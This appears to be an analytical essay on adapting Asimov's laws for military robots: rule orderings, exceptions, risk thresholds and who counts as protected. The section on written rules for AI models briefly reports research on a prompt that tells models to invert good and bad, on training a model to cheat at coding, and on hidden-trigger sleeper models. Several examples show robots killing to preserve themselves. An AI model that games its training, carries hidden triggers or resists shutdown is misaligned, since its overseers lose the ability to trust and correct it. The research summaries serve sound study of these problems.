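# Priority Orderings and Exception Clauses in Ethical Rules for Military Robots

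## Asimov's three laws and why armed forces cannot use them unchanged

Ethical rules for military robots specify whom a machine may harm, whose commands it follows and how far it goes to protect itself. They can take the form of software, standing orders or government policy. Discussion of them usually begins with the Three Laws of Robotics, from science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story "Runaround". Engineers and military writers have since drafted other rule sets for armed machines. Some are recognisably edits of Asimov's that keep much the same rules but reorder them, protect fewer people or add conditions.

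Asimov worked the laws out in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell. The technology consultant Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, gives them as follows:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. A robot "must obey orders given it by human beings". The duty lapses in one case: "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law".
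3. A robot also "must protect its own existence", but only "as long as" doing so breaks neither of the two laws above.

The laws rank human safety above obedience, and obedience above the robot's survival. Asimov expressed this ranking with the phrases "except where" and "as long as", which suspend a lower law when it conflicts with a higher one. This is a strict priority (also called lexical priority), in which a lower rule counts only among options that do equally well on every higher rule. An order therefore never outweighs even one injury to a human, no matter how urgent the order is or how many people repeat it.

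The second and third laws each contain an exception clause that applies only when following the law would conflict with a higher one, so neither clause creates a new permission to hurt anyone. The first law has no exception clause because no law ranks above it. Adding an exception that depends on facts about the world, such as "unless the person is an enemy soldier", would remove the first law's protection from some people.

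The first law also combines a prohibition (do not injure) with an obligation (do not stand by). In Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot", engineers remove the obligation because their robots keep rushing into mild radiation to rescue people who are in no danger. But a robot with only the prohibition could let go of a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it can catch the weight in time, and then not catch it.

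Together the laws are very restrictive. On Clarke's reading, a robot must abandon a task if continuing would injure someone, cannot serve as a tool or accomplice in murder, and may not defend itself if doing so would hurt a person. It apparently must also let people dismantle it if they tell it to. Asimov himself stated the main consequence, that nobody can order the robot to kill a human being, in a recording that opens an episode of the HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021).

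Asimov wrote the laws for fiction, not as an engineering specification. Clarke calls them a literary device and quotes Asimov's relief that their 61 words were ambiguous enough to keep supplying him with plots. In the stories, the laws are also part of the robot's brain circuitry, so a robot physically cannot break them, but real engineers have no comparable mechanism.

### Why an armed robot breaks the first law

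In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, the strategist Peter W. Singer (2009) wrote that the military, which funded much of robotics research, wanted robots that can kill, that obey only some people and that do not care about their own existence. Each of these requirements conflicts with one of Asimov's laws. The first law forbids harming people, but that is why armed forces mount Hellfire missiles on Reaper drones and machine guns on the ground robot MAARS. The second law requires a robot to obey any human being, but an army does not want its robot to take orders from Osama bin Laden, to use Singer's example. The third law requires a robot to protect itself, but a large part of the case for sending a robot is that it can be lost in place of a soldier.

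He called this "the very opposite" of Asimov's laws, which is a slight overstatement. The opposite of the first law would be a machine that harms everybody, whereas an army wants one that kills some people and spares the rest. It wants to narrow the second law, and Asimov had already moved partway towards this in the podcast recording, where he speaks of orders from "qualified personnel" rather than from human beings in general. Only the third law is dropped entirely, and perhaps not even that one, since Asimov justified it by saying that a robot is an expensive piece of equipment, which an army would also have reason to protect.

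Singer seems clearly right about the first law, though, and the problem extends beyond his examples. An unarmed scout robot that passes the position of an enemy platoon to an artillery crew injures nobody, but it does allow human beings to come to harm, and it's hard to see how it escapes being an accomplice in Clarke's sense. Read literally, the law would also require a stretcher-carrying robot to knock aside the rifle of a soldier taking aim next to it. So removing a robot's weapons does not make it compatible with the first law as long as it works for a side in a war.

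In Asimov's scheme, a robot may refuse an order only if it conflicts with the first law. If that law is deleted, the "except where" clause in the second law has nothing to refer to, and the robot carries out any order from an authorised person, lawful or not. *'I'm afraid I can't do that'* (Holland Michel, 2024) discusses whether armed robots should be able to disobey.

### What the law of war permits

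Hoffman observes in *When Asimov's Robots Encounter the Laws of War* that Asimov's prohibition on harming humans still has a strong hold on popular thinking. Armed forces, however, work under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. This law is based on the assumption that soldiers will kill other soldiers, and it regulates how they do so.

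Suppose a ground robot with a machine gun is watching a road. A truck stops outside a clinic and two men with rifles get out. This raises several questions, each with its own term.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Two men with rifles at a clinic may be enemy soldiers, or they may be guarding it against looters, and the rifles alone are not enough to tell which. A person's status can also change. Forces must not attack fighters who are wounded or surrendering, so a man who was a lawful target stops being one when he drops his rifle and raises his hands.

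Proportionality concerns everyone else in the area. It is the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage expected. Harm to civilians or their property that an attack causes without aiming at them is collateral damage, and the law tolerates some of it. How much depends partly on military necessity, which in the robot rule sets means how much a target matters to the mission: a truck full of anti-aircraft missiles would score higher than a truck full of blankets. (Lawyers also use the phrase for a broader principle, that force must serve a legitimate military purpose.)

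Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when and how its people may use force in a given operation. They can be stricter than the law. For example, a commander might forbid shooting within 200 metres of a clinic unless someone there fires first, even where the law would allow an attack.

Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, names distinction and proportionality as the principles at the centre of legal doubts about autonomous weapons. Distinction can at least be written in Asimov's format, by keeping the prohibition on harm but limiting its protection to people who are not lawful targets. Proportionality does not fit this format because it requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. Under a strict priority, one expected civilian death would rule out an attack however much depended on it. Under the law of war, the test is whether that death would be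 excessive, which a ranking of rules cannot express.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), a paper setting out the views of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on such weapons, uses a similar definition and counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selecting a target. The ICRC knew that this broad definition covers some weapons already in service, and chose it on the grounds that existing weapons give people something real to judge by; others prefer a narrower one. A Reaper whose crew picks the target is not autonomous even under the broad definition. Singer's argument still applies to that aircraft, since firing the missile breaks the first law whoever chose the target. But rules inside the machine matter far more when no person chooses the target.

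### What a robot can recognise

By 2009 the first law was out of date because armed robots already existed. The South Korean government had released videos of robotic border guards, and the debate was about whether an armed robot could be humane. Even unarmed robots could not reliably follow the law. To avoid injuring people, a robot has to know that they are there, and preferably what they are about to do, and the robots of the time could do neither reliably. Commercial face-recognition software was inadequate even when a person stood still in a fixed position. Many robots that supposedly recognised people were detecting heat and movement, which works only in restricted settings.

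Asimov's laws also pose a basic programming problem. Singer quotes Rodney Brooks of iRobot, maker of the PackBot military robot, as saying that his robots did not follow the laws because he could not build the laws into them. The roboticist Daniel Wilson complained that the laws are in English and asked how anyone was supposed to program that.

Machine perception has improved a good deal since then, but unevenly. Spider's Web, a Polish technology site, describes Germany's funding of 50,000 Ukrainian Shrike attack drones with software that follows and hits a moving target in the last phase of flight. Paweł Wawrzyński of the IDEAS research institute explains that tracking a target is easier than selecting one. To track, the program needs no precise model of the object, because it only looks in each new frame for the thing a person has already pointed out. To select a target, it must search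 the whole image for something that fits a pattern. The same kind of vision algorithm may do both, but a person who lets it select the target hands over a much larger decision. Wawrzyński adds that remote control by an operator is still the standard, and the site notes that the Shrike deliveries do not prove that drones are choosing their own targets.

The 2009 objection has therefore lost some of its force about perception, but it still holds for intent. Baptista, reporting for Reuters in September 2026, cites the ICRC's caution that autonomous weapons may struggle to interpret signs of surrender, because the judgement can depend on context and on what the person intends. Tracking a running man with a camera does not establish whether he is attacking or fleeing, and distinction depends on knowing which.

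### The PLA Daily commentary

People still judge robots by Asimov's laws, including in military newspapers. In July 2025 Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang wrote in the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, that militarised humanoid robots "clearly violate" the first law. Dang reports in the South China Morning Post article *China’s military mouthpiece warns of ‘moral pitfalls’ of humanoid fighters* that they warned large-scale use could lead to indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths, and called for ethical and legal research.

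Red Hot Cyber's *China calls for ethical and legal review of military humanoid robots* (2025) reports on a Chinese text that called for Asimov's laws to be rewritten. The new version would be based on subordination to, respect for and protection of humans, and would require robots that can limit their use of force and stop an attack when necessary. The exact wording should be treated with some caution, because the article summarizes the South China Morning Post's coverage of the Chinese text. If the order of the three principles is a ranking, obedience has moved above safety, but the summary gives no sign that a ranking was intended. It also doesn't specify which humans the robot should protect, which is the main difficulty in applying that principle in war.

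The human shape makes no difference under the first law, because a tracked robot with the same gun breaks it too. Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023), in *Military robots should not look like a humans*, object to the shape for a separate reason, arguing that it may put more human lives at risk and so undercut the main reason for using robots in war.

The commentary is weak evidence of Chinese policy. The newspaper did not give the authors' affiliations, and it has printed material that suggests a different view. Baptista describes a PLA Daily article from the same month, possibly the same one, which discussed how robots might be authorised to fire on a living target that a human had verified. In August 2026 the newspaper urged researchers to move new technology faster from laboratories to training grounds for robotic "combatants". China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI-powered weapons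 should remain under human control, and Reuters found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational Chinese unit.

### Four changes to the laws

Writers can make four kinds of changes to adapt Asimov's format for a robot that an army could use, while still keeping some of it. Many proposals combine several of these changes.

- They can reorder the rules, for instance by putting obedience above human safety. Three rules allow six orderings, and the resulting machines behave very differently.
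- They can narrow the protected group. The National Interest's *The Third Offset Must Update Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (2016) pictures a machine loaded with a declared "foe", and sets aside as beyond its scope the question of how to sort a neutral party into friend or foe. For anyone concerned with distinction, that is the hard part.
- They can strengthen the self-preservation rule, so that the robot may use force to save itself, or remove it, so that the robot is expendable.
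- They can add exceptions, leaving the ban on harm at the top of the list and attaching an "unless" to it. The rule then protects people only as well as the machine can tell whether the condition holds.

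## How the order of the rules decides what a robot does

Reordering Asimov's laws leaves the wording of each rule alone, but it can turn a robot that refuses to shoot at a crowd into one that shoots when told to. As a procedure, strict priority works like this:

1. List the actions open to the robot.
2. Score each action on the top rule, keep those with the best score and discard the rest.
3. Score the remaining actions on the second rule, and again keep only the best.
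4. Repeat with the third rule. If several actions are still left, the robot can take any of them.

When a robot filters its possible actions by each rule in turn, an action removed at one step never comes back, however well it would have done on a later rule. This is called "lexical" or "lexicographic" ordering because alphabetical order works the same way, with the second letter of a word mattering only when the first letters match. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper on systems that learn by trial and error, uses this kind of filtering to define the best behaviour for a ranked list of goals. Its definition also allows a tolerance at each step, so an option can stay in if it is only slightly worse than the best. Setting every tolerance to zero gives strict priority.

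Software can apply rules in order of priority, and a programmer can prove that it does. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a program that used Asimov's laws to choose between tasks for a robot working near a person. If the person seemed about to walk towards something dangerous, a planner suggested points where the robot could cut them off, and the program ranked the suggestions law by law. The researchers then used a model checker, a tool that goes through every possible run of a program, to test every way two or three tasks could compare. The program chose a task that broke the third law only when every other task broke the first or second. Dennis and Fisher point out that this check confirms the program follows its ranking but doesn't establish that people want that ranking.

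### Six orderings in three cases

The three rules are H (do not harm humans), O (obey orders) and S (protect yourself). For simplicity, H covers every human being and forbids causing harm but imposes no duty to rescue. Orders come from someone with the authority to give them, and an action either satisfies a rule or doesn't.

In case 1, a commander orders an armed robot to clear a street full of civilians. The robot can fire on them, withdraw, or leave its gun behind and drive slowly into the street. Driving in gets people to move, but someone in the crowd wrecks the robot. In case 2, the order is to fire on the civilians, and the robot can either fire or refuse and withdraw. In case 3, a man orders the robot to let him destroy it, and it can submit or shoot him.

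| Case | Action | Harms nobody (H) | Obeys (O) | Robot survives (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Clear the street" | Fire on the civilians | no | yes | yes |
| | Advance unarmed | yes | yes | no |
| | Withdraw | yes | no | yes |
| 2. "Fire on them" | Fire | no | yes | yes |
| | Refuse and withdraw | yes | no | yes |
| 3. "Submit to destruction" | Submit | yes | yes | no |
| | Shoot the man | no | no | yes |

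Running the procedure on these scores gives the results below. The last column shows the verdicts from *The Three Laws of Robotics*, a humorous 2015 xkcd comic by Randall Munroe that covers the same six orderings.

| Order | 1. "Clear the street" | 2. "Fire on them" | 3. "Submit to destruction" | Cartoon's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOS (Asimov's) | advance | refuse | submit | balanced world |
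| HSO | withdraw | refuse | submit | frustrating world |
| OHS | advance | fire | submit | killbot hellscape |
| OSH | fire | fire | submit | killbot hellscape |
| SHO | withdraw | refuse | shoot | terrifying standoff |
| SOH | fire | fire | shoot | killbot hellscape |

In case 1 under OSH, obedience comes first and rules out withdrawing. Self-preservation comes next and rules out the unarmed advance, since that would wreck the robot. Only firing is left, so the harm rule can't change the outcome, and the civilians die. Swapping the two lower rules gives OHS. The harm rule now applies while both firing and the unarmed advance are still available, and it rules out firing. The robot drives into the street unarmed, and the civilians live.

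The cartoon's verdicts match case 2 exactly. All three "hellscapes" put obedience above avoiding harm, and their robots are the three that fire when told to. Munroe draws the HSO robot as a Mars rover that laughs at an order to explore and refuses because it is cold and it would die. The SHO robot is a factory arm that is willing to build cars but threatens to vaporise anyone who tries to unplug it, much as in case 3.

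The cartoon gives OHS and OSH the same drawing and label, even though the table shows that they treat the crowd in case 1 very differently. A page on a fan-written wiki, explain xkcd's *The Three Laws of Robotics*, does separate them. It rates OSH as even worse, since that robot can also kill to protect itself, but notes that a person under attack could order it to stop and it would have to obey, which fits the "submit" in case 3. The page also suggests that an OHS robot might kill anyone who gets in the way of its orders, including the person who gave them. Under strict priority, this holds only if no harmless action, such as driving around the person, obeys the order equally well.

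Case 3 also supports the cartoon more than it should, because it gives the robot only two actions. Suppose the robot can also roll away, which disobeys the order but harms nobody and saves the robot. Then none of the six robots shoots. SHO, SOH and HSO roll away, and the other three still submit. In case 3, the robots that put themselves first shoot only if they cannot leave, or if shooting is even slightly safer for them than leaving. A designer who predicts a robot's behaviour from its rules alone, without considering which actions it will have, can easily get this wrong.

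### A harm rule below obedience

When obedience ranks above harm, the harm rule can decide between ways of carrying out an order, but it can never stop the order. If a commander says "Clear the street," the OHS robot can choose a harmless way to obey because the order doesn't specify a method. "Fire on them" does specify one, so the robot must fire. How much the harm rule protects people therefore depends on how specific the commander's order is.

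Even a vague order protects people only if the robot treats obedience as all or nothing. Firing and driving then tie on the top rule, and the rule against harm decides between them. If the robot instead measures how well it obeys, and firing empties the street in ten seconds while driving takes ten minutes, firing scores higher on the top rule and the OHS robot fires. A promise that a robot will "complete its mission with the least possible harm" describes this ordering, but it gives little assurance of safety unless one knows how the robot scores the mission.

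Putting the harm rule first is safer, but the "refuse" entries in the table depend on leaving out the duty to rescue. If that duty is restored, the robot has to compare injuries. Clarke gives the example of a person who threatens to kill himself unless a robot hurts someone else. If he orders the robot to break an arm and the threat is credible, a robot that minimises harm should break the arm. The commander in case 2 could do the same by threatening to shell the whole district unless the robot fires on one man.

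### When every risk counts

So far each action has either harmed someone or not. Real actions carry risks, and this is where strict priority runs into serious trouble.

Suppose a supply robot ranks its rules as Asimov did, and a commander orders it to carry water across a town. The trip has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian, and staying parked has none. Staying parked does better on the top rule, so the robot stays parked without considering the order. Adding the duty to rescue doesn't make it consider the order either. The robot then compares the danger of driving with the danger of people going thirsty and chooses the smaller one, however slight the difference. Two measured risks are almost never exactly equal, so the rules about orders and self-preservation almost never affect what the robot does.

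This also changes the table. A tracked robot might crush someone's foot however slowly it drives into a crowd. If that counts, the HOS robot withdraws in case 1 and its row becomes identical to HSO, so the ordering that the cartoon calls balanced has the same results as the one it calls frustrating.

The problem isn't specific to the harm rule. In the cartoon's hover text, a self-driving car with the SHO ordering is told to drive to a car dealership, so it locks its doors and asks how long humans take to starve. Strict priority would lead to this behavior. The car could refuse the instruction and let the passenger out, but he might still sell it the next week, and any reduction in that risk, however small, outranks his life.

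Clarke noticed the difficulty in Asimov's own stories, where a robot often cannot act at all without some danger to a human. He concluded that a useful robot has to judge how far it can breach the laws while keeping the risk tolerable. His example is the robot Robbie, who snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. I don't think it is his best example, strictly speaking, and

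 strict priority copes with it easily, because being winded is a smaller harm than being run over. The parked supply robot is harder, since doing nothing there is perfectly safe.

Clarke also asks how a robot should compare a high chance of a small injury with a low chance of a grave one, and finds that Asimov's stories are inconsistent on this. If one route has a 50% chance of bruising somebody and another has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing somebody, a robot that minimizes the chance of any harm would take the second route, while a robot that avoids the worst possible outcome would take the first. Both follow fair readings of "do not harm humans", so the order of the rules can't determine the robot's choice until someone decides how to score harm under the top rule.

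Very small harms can also make other kinds of absolute rule fail. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart-home program meant to evacuate people from a house fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. They had given people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because the lights use electricity. People need light to find their way out, so the program classed the lights as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher say that people signing off the rules could easily miss this mistake, and now lean towards treating the electricity use as a side effect of the lights, which would allow the evacuation.

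### Thresholds and slack

One fix is to set a threshold below which the robot treats a risk as zero. If the threshold is one in 100,000, the supply robot treats a trip with a one-in-a-million risk as no riskier than staying parked, so it follows the order to deliver water. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a version in which every goal except the last has a threshold and counts as satisfied once it reaches it.

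Under a threshold, risks below the limit don't count against an action, so the robot will expose a bystander to a one-in-110,000 risk just to avoid scratching its own paint. Small risks also add up. A robot that takes 10,000 separate actions, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of killing someone, has roughly a 10% chance of killing at least one person, even though no single action broke the limit.

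Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, worked on a related fix called slack. They argue that a strict ranking can be "too rigid", because it rules out trades such as a large saving in cost for a minimal risk. Slack lets the planner do slightly worse on a higher-ranked goal if a lower-ranked one benefits, but only up to a fixed amount, however large the benefit.

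Slack and a threshold give different results when every option is bad. Suppose a robot is carrying someone out of a burning building, and the safest route poses a 5% risk to that person. No route meets a threshold of 1%, so the designer has to specify what the robot does in that case. Slack of one percentage point is measured from the safest available route, so the robot may consider any route with a risk of up to 6%.

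In the mathematics, the planner keeps action *a* at step *i* if

best available score on goal *i* − score of *a* on goal *i* ≤ η,

where η (eta) is the slack for a single action. Wray and colleagues were aware that small concessions add up, so they start from the total loss they will accept on a goal, δ (delta), and set η = (1 − γ)δ. Here γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less. With γ = 0.9 and a total allowance of 10, each action may give up 1. Even if the planner gives up the full 1 every time, the discounted losses are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which never exceeds 10. This is a real guarantee, though discounting is easier to defend for travel time than for deaths. A death ten steps from now would count for only about a third of a death today.

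One test of the method used a simulated car that can drive itself on main roads, with street maps from ten cities. The planner had two goals, a short trip and little manual driving by a tired person. When the driver was alert, the short trip came first, but the planner could add up to ten seconds to use roads where the car drives itself. When the driver was tired, reducing manual driving came first. In part of Boston, the planner chose the direct route for an alert driver and a longer, self-driven route for a tired one.

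In the driving example, the slack gives up a little time for safety. When the driver is tired, and so in danger, Wray and colleagues want no slack on the goal of using safer roads. Slack on an armed robot's harm rule would instead give up some safety for obedience, so the driving result offers little reassurance about such a robot. The car also changes the order of its goals depending on the driver's state. A military robot could do the same depending on whether it is in combat, and whoever controls that switch would control the ranking.

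Wray and Zilberstein, in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, extended the model to machines that cannot fully observe their situation, as is normal for a robot in a war. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses the same layer-by-layer filtering with a small slack, but its top goal is to minimize the worst single cost on a route instead of the total. That may suit a vehicle avoiding one very dangerous crossing, but it would be a terrible way to score deaths, because killing a second person in the same way as the first would not increase the worst cost.

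### Weights and the robot in "Runaround"

The other repair drops the filtering. Each rule gets a weight in points, and the robot takes the action with the highest total. Suppose an action gets 4 points for harming nobody, 2 for obeying and 1 for keeping the robot intact. In case 1 the unarmed advance gets 6, withdrawing gets 5 and firing gets 3, so the robot advances, as it does under Asimov's ordering. These weights match the HOS row in all three cases because 4 is more than 2 and 1 together.

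The same weights make the robot behave very differently when harm is a risk rather than a certainty. Obeying is worth 2 points and harming a person loses 4, so the robot will accept up to a 50% chance of harming someone in order to obey. To bring that limit down to one in a million, the designer has to raise the weight on harm from 4 to 2 million. Whatever the weights, a large enough benefit will still lead the robot to hurt a person. A robot with a threshold refuses any risk above its limit regardless of the benefit, but below the limit it treats trivial and great benefits alike. A person has to choose a number for either design. Strict priority also has a number, but it looks simpler because that number is zero.

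In "Runaround," Asimov's first story about the laws, a robot already weighs them against each other. Two men on Mercury find that their life support is short of selenium and send the robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a pool. They word the order casually, so its pull on him is weak. Speedy was very expensive, so his makers had strengthened his third law, which requires him to protect himself. The pool is somewhat dangerous, and as he gets closer, the push to protect himself grows until it equals the pull of the order. He ends up running in a circle around the pool.

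An example with made-up numbers shows why Speedy moves in a circle. If the order pulls him forward with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes him back with a strength of 100 divided by the square of the distance in metres, the two balance at 5 metres. At 10 metres the push is 1, so he advances, and at 2 metres it is 25, so he retreats. A more urgent order with a pull of 25 would bring him to within 2 metres, while making the third law four times as strong would keep him 10 metres away. When the men in the story add a second danger to his path, he settles into a new balance.

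Under a strict reading of the laws, none of this could happen, because orders outrank self-preservation and Speedy would go to the pool however much it damaged him. The first law does work strictly in the story. One of the men finally breaks the circle by walking out into the deadly heat, and Speedy rushes to save him. The plot also depends on Speedy not knowing what the selenium is for, since otherwise the first law would have sent him to the pool at once.

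Clarke classes the story as a case of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay. He suggests that a robot should recognise when it is stuck, then pick an option at random or move a short distance and think again. Moving a short distance would not help Speedy, who would drift back to his circle. Speedy gets stuck because he decides again at every step. A planner that used the same weights but compared whole trips, fetching the selenium or going home, would pick one and finish it.

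Wray and colleagues proved that weights can't always reproduce a ranking, using an example with four situations and two goals. The goals swap places in the ranking from one situation to the next, and no single pair of weights gives the right action in all four. The proof depends on this swapping. If the ranking is fixed and the list of options is finite, weights with large enough gaps between them will reproduce it, as 4, 2 and 1 did above. Weights also save little time. For their New York map, the planner needed about 16,200 seconds with the ranking and 14,500 with weights on the same processor.

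### Clarke's longer list

Asimov's robots do things that three laws cannot explain, so in the second half of his article, published in 1994, Clarke wrote out the laws that the stories seemed to assume. From the top, a robot on his list must:

- not act at all unless its actions are subject to the laws (the Meta-Law);
- protect humanity as a whole (Law Zero);
- protect individual human beings;
- obey human beings;
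- obey any robot placed above it;
- protect the robot placed above it;
- protect itself;
- do the job it was programmed for (Law Four).

A separate Procreation Law forbids a robot to help build another robot that is not subject to the laws. Without that law and the Meta-Law, seven duties remain to be ranked. They can be put in 5,040 orders, compared with six for three duties.

The length of the list causes trouble for the laws at the bottom. Clarke added Law Four, which requires a robot to do its job, because having to give it constant orders would be inefficient and tiresome. But Law Four ranks below the robot's duty to protect itself. A patrol robot with no current order will therefore stay in its shed, because patrolling wears out its tracks and might get it blown up. It patrols only if somebody orders it to, which is the chore Law Four was meant to remove. A threshold on self-preservation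 would fix this, but it would add another number to the list.

Robots that command other robots create new conflicts. In a convoy, a truck under the command of the lead vehicle would have to put itself between that vehicle and a rocket, even if its load of blood then never reached the hospital. If the truck knew that a patient would die without the blood, the law protecting individual humans would take priority. Clarke also retells a murder from Asimov's fiction that no ranking would have prevented. A man tells one robot to put a chemical in a glass of milk and another to serve the milk. Neither robot knows enough to see that it is harming anyone. Military work is often divided in the same way, with one machine finding a target, another passing on the coordinates and a third firing.

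Clarke thought that even the laws he listed would not always produce the right behaviour, and that any realistic set would have to be far more complex than Asimov's. He expected that an attempt to agree on one would end in "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program.

### Written rules in AI models

Roboticists objected in 2009 that the laws are in English, but programming may no longer be the obstacle, because a language model can read English and an engineer can paste the rules into its instructions. Three recent papers tested whether doing so makes a difference.

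*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls such a list of rules a constitution. It introduces the ASIMOV Benchmark, a set of questions built from robot camera images, US hospital injury reports and invented dilemmas. In a typical question, a robot chef has a customer waiting and receives an instruction to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model being tested judges whether the instruction is undesirable or, if it has been given a constitution, whether the instruction violates the rules. Its score is how often its answers match the judgement of human raters.

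In a harder version, the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly. The idea is that any good judgement that remains must come from the written rules.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used the same two versions with questions based on science fiction. A language model recalled key decisions by robots and AIs in 824 works and generated alternatives. Three people rated 264 possible answers to 51 of the questions, and the main results cover the 189 answers on which they all agreed. The fictional machines' original decisions matched the raters' judgments only 21.2% of the time.

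The table gives the scores of one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in both papers. The best AI-written list is different in each paper, but both lists have 128 rules.

| Rules in the prompt | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, good and bad swapped | SciFi, normal | SciFi, good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once by AI | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
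| Best generated list | 87.7% | 80.9% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Written rules clearly have an effect when the model has instructions to misbehave. In normal use, the Three Laws add only 1.5 points on the ASIMOV Benchmark. On the hospital questions alone, they lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. The comparison with no rules is also slightly unfair, as both papers acknowledge, because asking whether something is desirable is vaguer than asking whether it breaks a rule.

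Sermanet and colleagues think long lists are more robust because they are specific. A model needs a concept of good and bad to decide what counts as harm, but not to tell whether a robot has left a fenced area. Length is a drawback, since the best list on the ASIMOV Benchmark has about 298,000 characters and the Three Laws have 370. Specific rules can also lead to bad decisions. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana, citing a rule to protect fragile items.

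To produce the amended Three Laws, the AI looked for cases where a law gives a bad result and rewrote the law to fit them. For example, a robot might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because cutting a patient is an injury, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm instead. This roughly replaces an absolute rule with a weighing of harms. The amended laws leave more to the model's judgement, so their effect depends on how good that judgement is. They got the highest normal score in the SciFi column, but did much worse than the original laws on both benchmarks when good and bad were swapped.

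One generated rule, drawn from the robot uprising in the play *R.U.R.*, forbade starting violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". During the amending process, the AI flagged this exception as a loophole and rewrote the rule to forbid self-defence that poses any risk to a human. This restored the priority of avoiding harm to humans over the robot's self-preservation.

The third paper, *Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026), trains a model on the laws instead of putting them in its instructions. It builds on the finding that teaching a language model to cheat at coding tasks can make it behave badly in general. Kolář trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on such tasks while a frozen copy of it checked the answers against the Three Laws. When the copy flagged an answer as unethical, the training steered the model towards a better one. A larger model then scored the trained model's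 replies to 24 harmless questions. The average score over five runs was 91 out of 100 with the check and 85 without it.

Kolář then replaced the Three Laws with other standards: the laws plus the Zeroth Law, what Jesus would do, and what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do. The change made almost no difference. The check seems to work by prompting the model to use what it has already learned about decent behaviour, and if so, the ranking inside the Three Laws contributes little. The method was also tested on "sleeper" models, which behave well until a trigger sets off hidden bad behaviour. It failed to detect them when the trigger was absent.

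These results provide little evidence about the six orderings because the comparisons change the wording, length and source of the rules without isolating their order. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving a model the same three rules in all six orders, presenting the three cases each time, and checking whether its answers match the table.

None of the papers tests a weapon. The models judge or write text, and most of the questions concern kitchens, ladders and lawnmowers. The closest to a military decision is a question adapted from *The Terminator*, in which a defence network is about to launch a nuclear strike on cities. The raters all said it should hold back, and Gemini gave the same answer when using a generated constitution. A military robot would face harder decisions, in which its own side expects it to kill some of the people in front of it and spare the others.

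## Whose safety and whose orders count: humans, friends and owners

A rule set can keep Asimov's ranking and still protect very few people if its first law doesn't cover all humans. J. G. Randall, a former Marine who became a stockbroker, predicted in The National Interest that the military will "by default" replace "human" with "friend" in that law. It would then forbid a robot to injure a friend or, through inaction, to let a friend come to harm.

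The substitution relies on identification friend or foe (IFF), the methods armed forces use to check quickly whether a target is one of their own. Randall pictures a commander's screen with the good guys in blue and the bad guys in red. In electronic IFF, a radar usually sends a coded signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft or vehicle returns the right reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the target is friendly, but a target that doesn't reply could be an enemy, a farmer on a tractor, or a friend with a broken transmitter.

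In the example of the street full of civilians, if the rules protect every "human", a robot with Asimov's ranking drives in unarmed when ordered to clear the street and refuses when ordered to fire. If the rules protect only a "friend", nobody in the crowd qualifies. Firing then harms no friend, obeys either order and keeps the robot intact, so the robot fires in both cases. It does so under all six orderings, because no ranking can rule out an action that satisfies every rule.

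Replacing "human" with "friend" also changes the duty to rescue. Asimov's robot may not save one person by shooting another, because the ban on injury covers both. A law that protects only friends removes that restraint. If a sniper in a block of flats is firing at the robot's squad, the robot has to act, and the law gives it no reason to prefer a careful shot to bringing down the building. If the commander then sees families at the windows and orders a ceasefire, the robot must keep firing for as long as the sniper endangers the squad, because a friend's safety outranks orders.

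Randall required a ["human trigger puller"], who can see that a crowd is unarmed, so his proposal is safer than the rule alone. But he also thought the next logical step was to program machines to choose targets using set criteria, and once they do, much more depends on which noun the rule uses.

### Five people on a battlefield

The table compares Asimov's noun, Randall's noun and the law of war for five people a robot might meet.

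| Person | "Human" | "Friend" | Law of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend (a soldier on the robot's side) | protected | protected | mostly left to the army's own rules |
| Enemy fighter | protected | not protected | may be attacked |
| Surrendering enemy fighter | protected | not protected | protected |
| Civilian | protected | not protected | may not be targeted, but may suffer collateral damage that is not excessive |
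| Unidentified person | protected | not protected | presumed civilian unless information indicates otherwise |

An army that wants its robots to fight lawfully needs to change the rule only for enemy fighters, but replacing "human" with "friend" also changes it for three other groups. A man who surrenders changes his status but not his side. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems check only which side he is on, so they can't detect the surrender. They get no reply from him either before or after he raises his hands.

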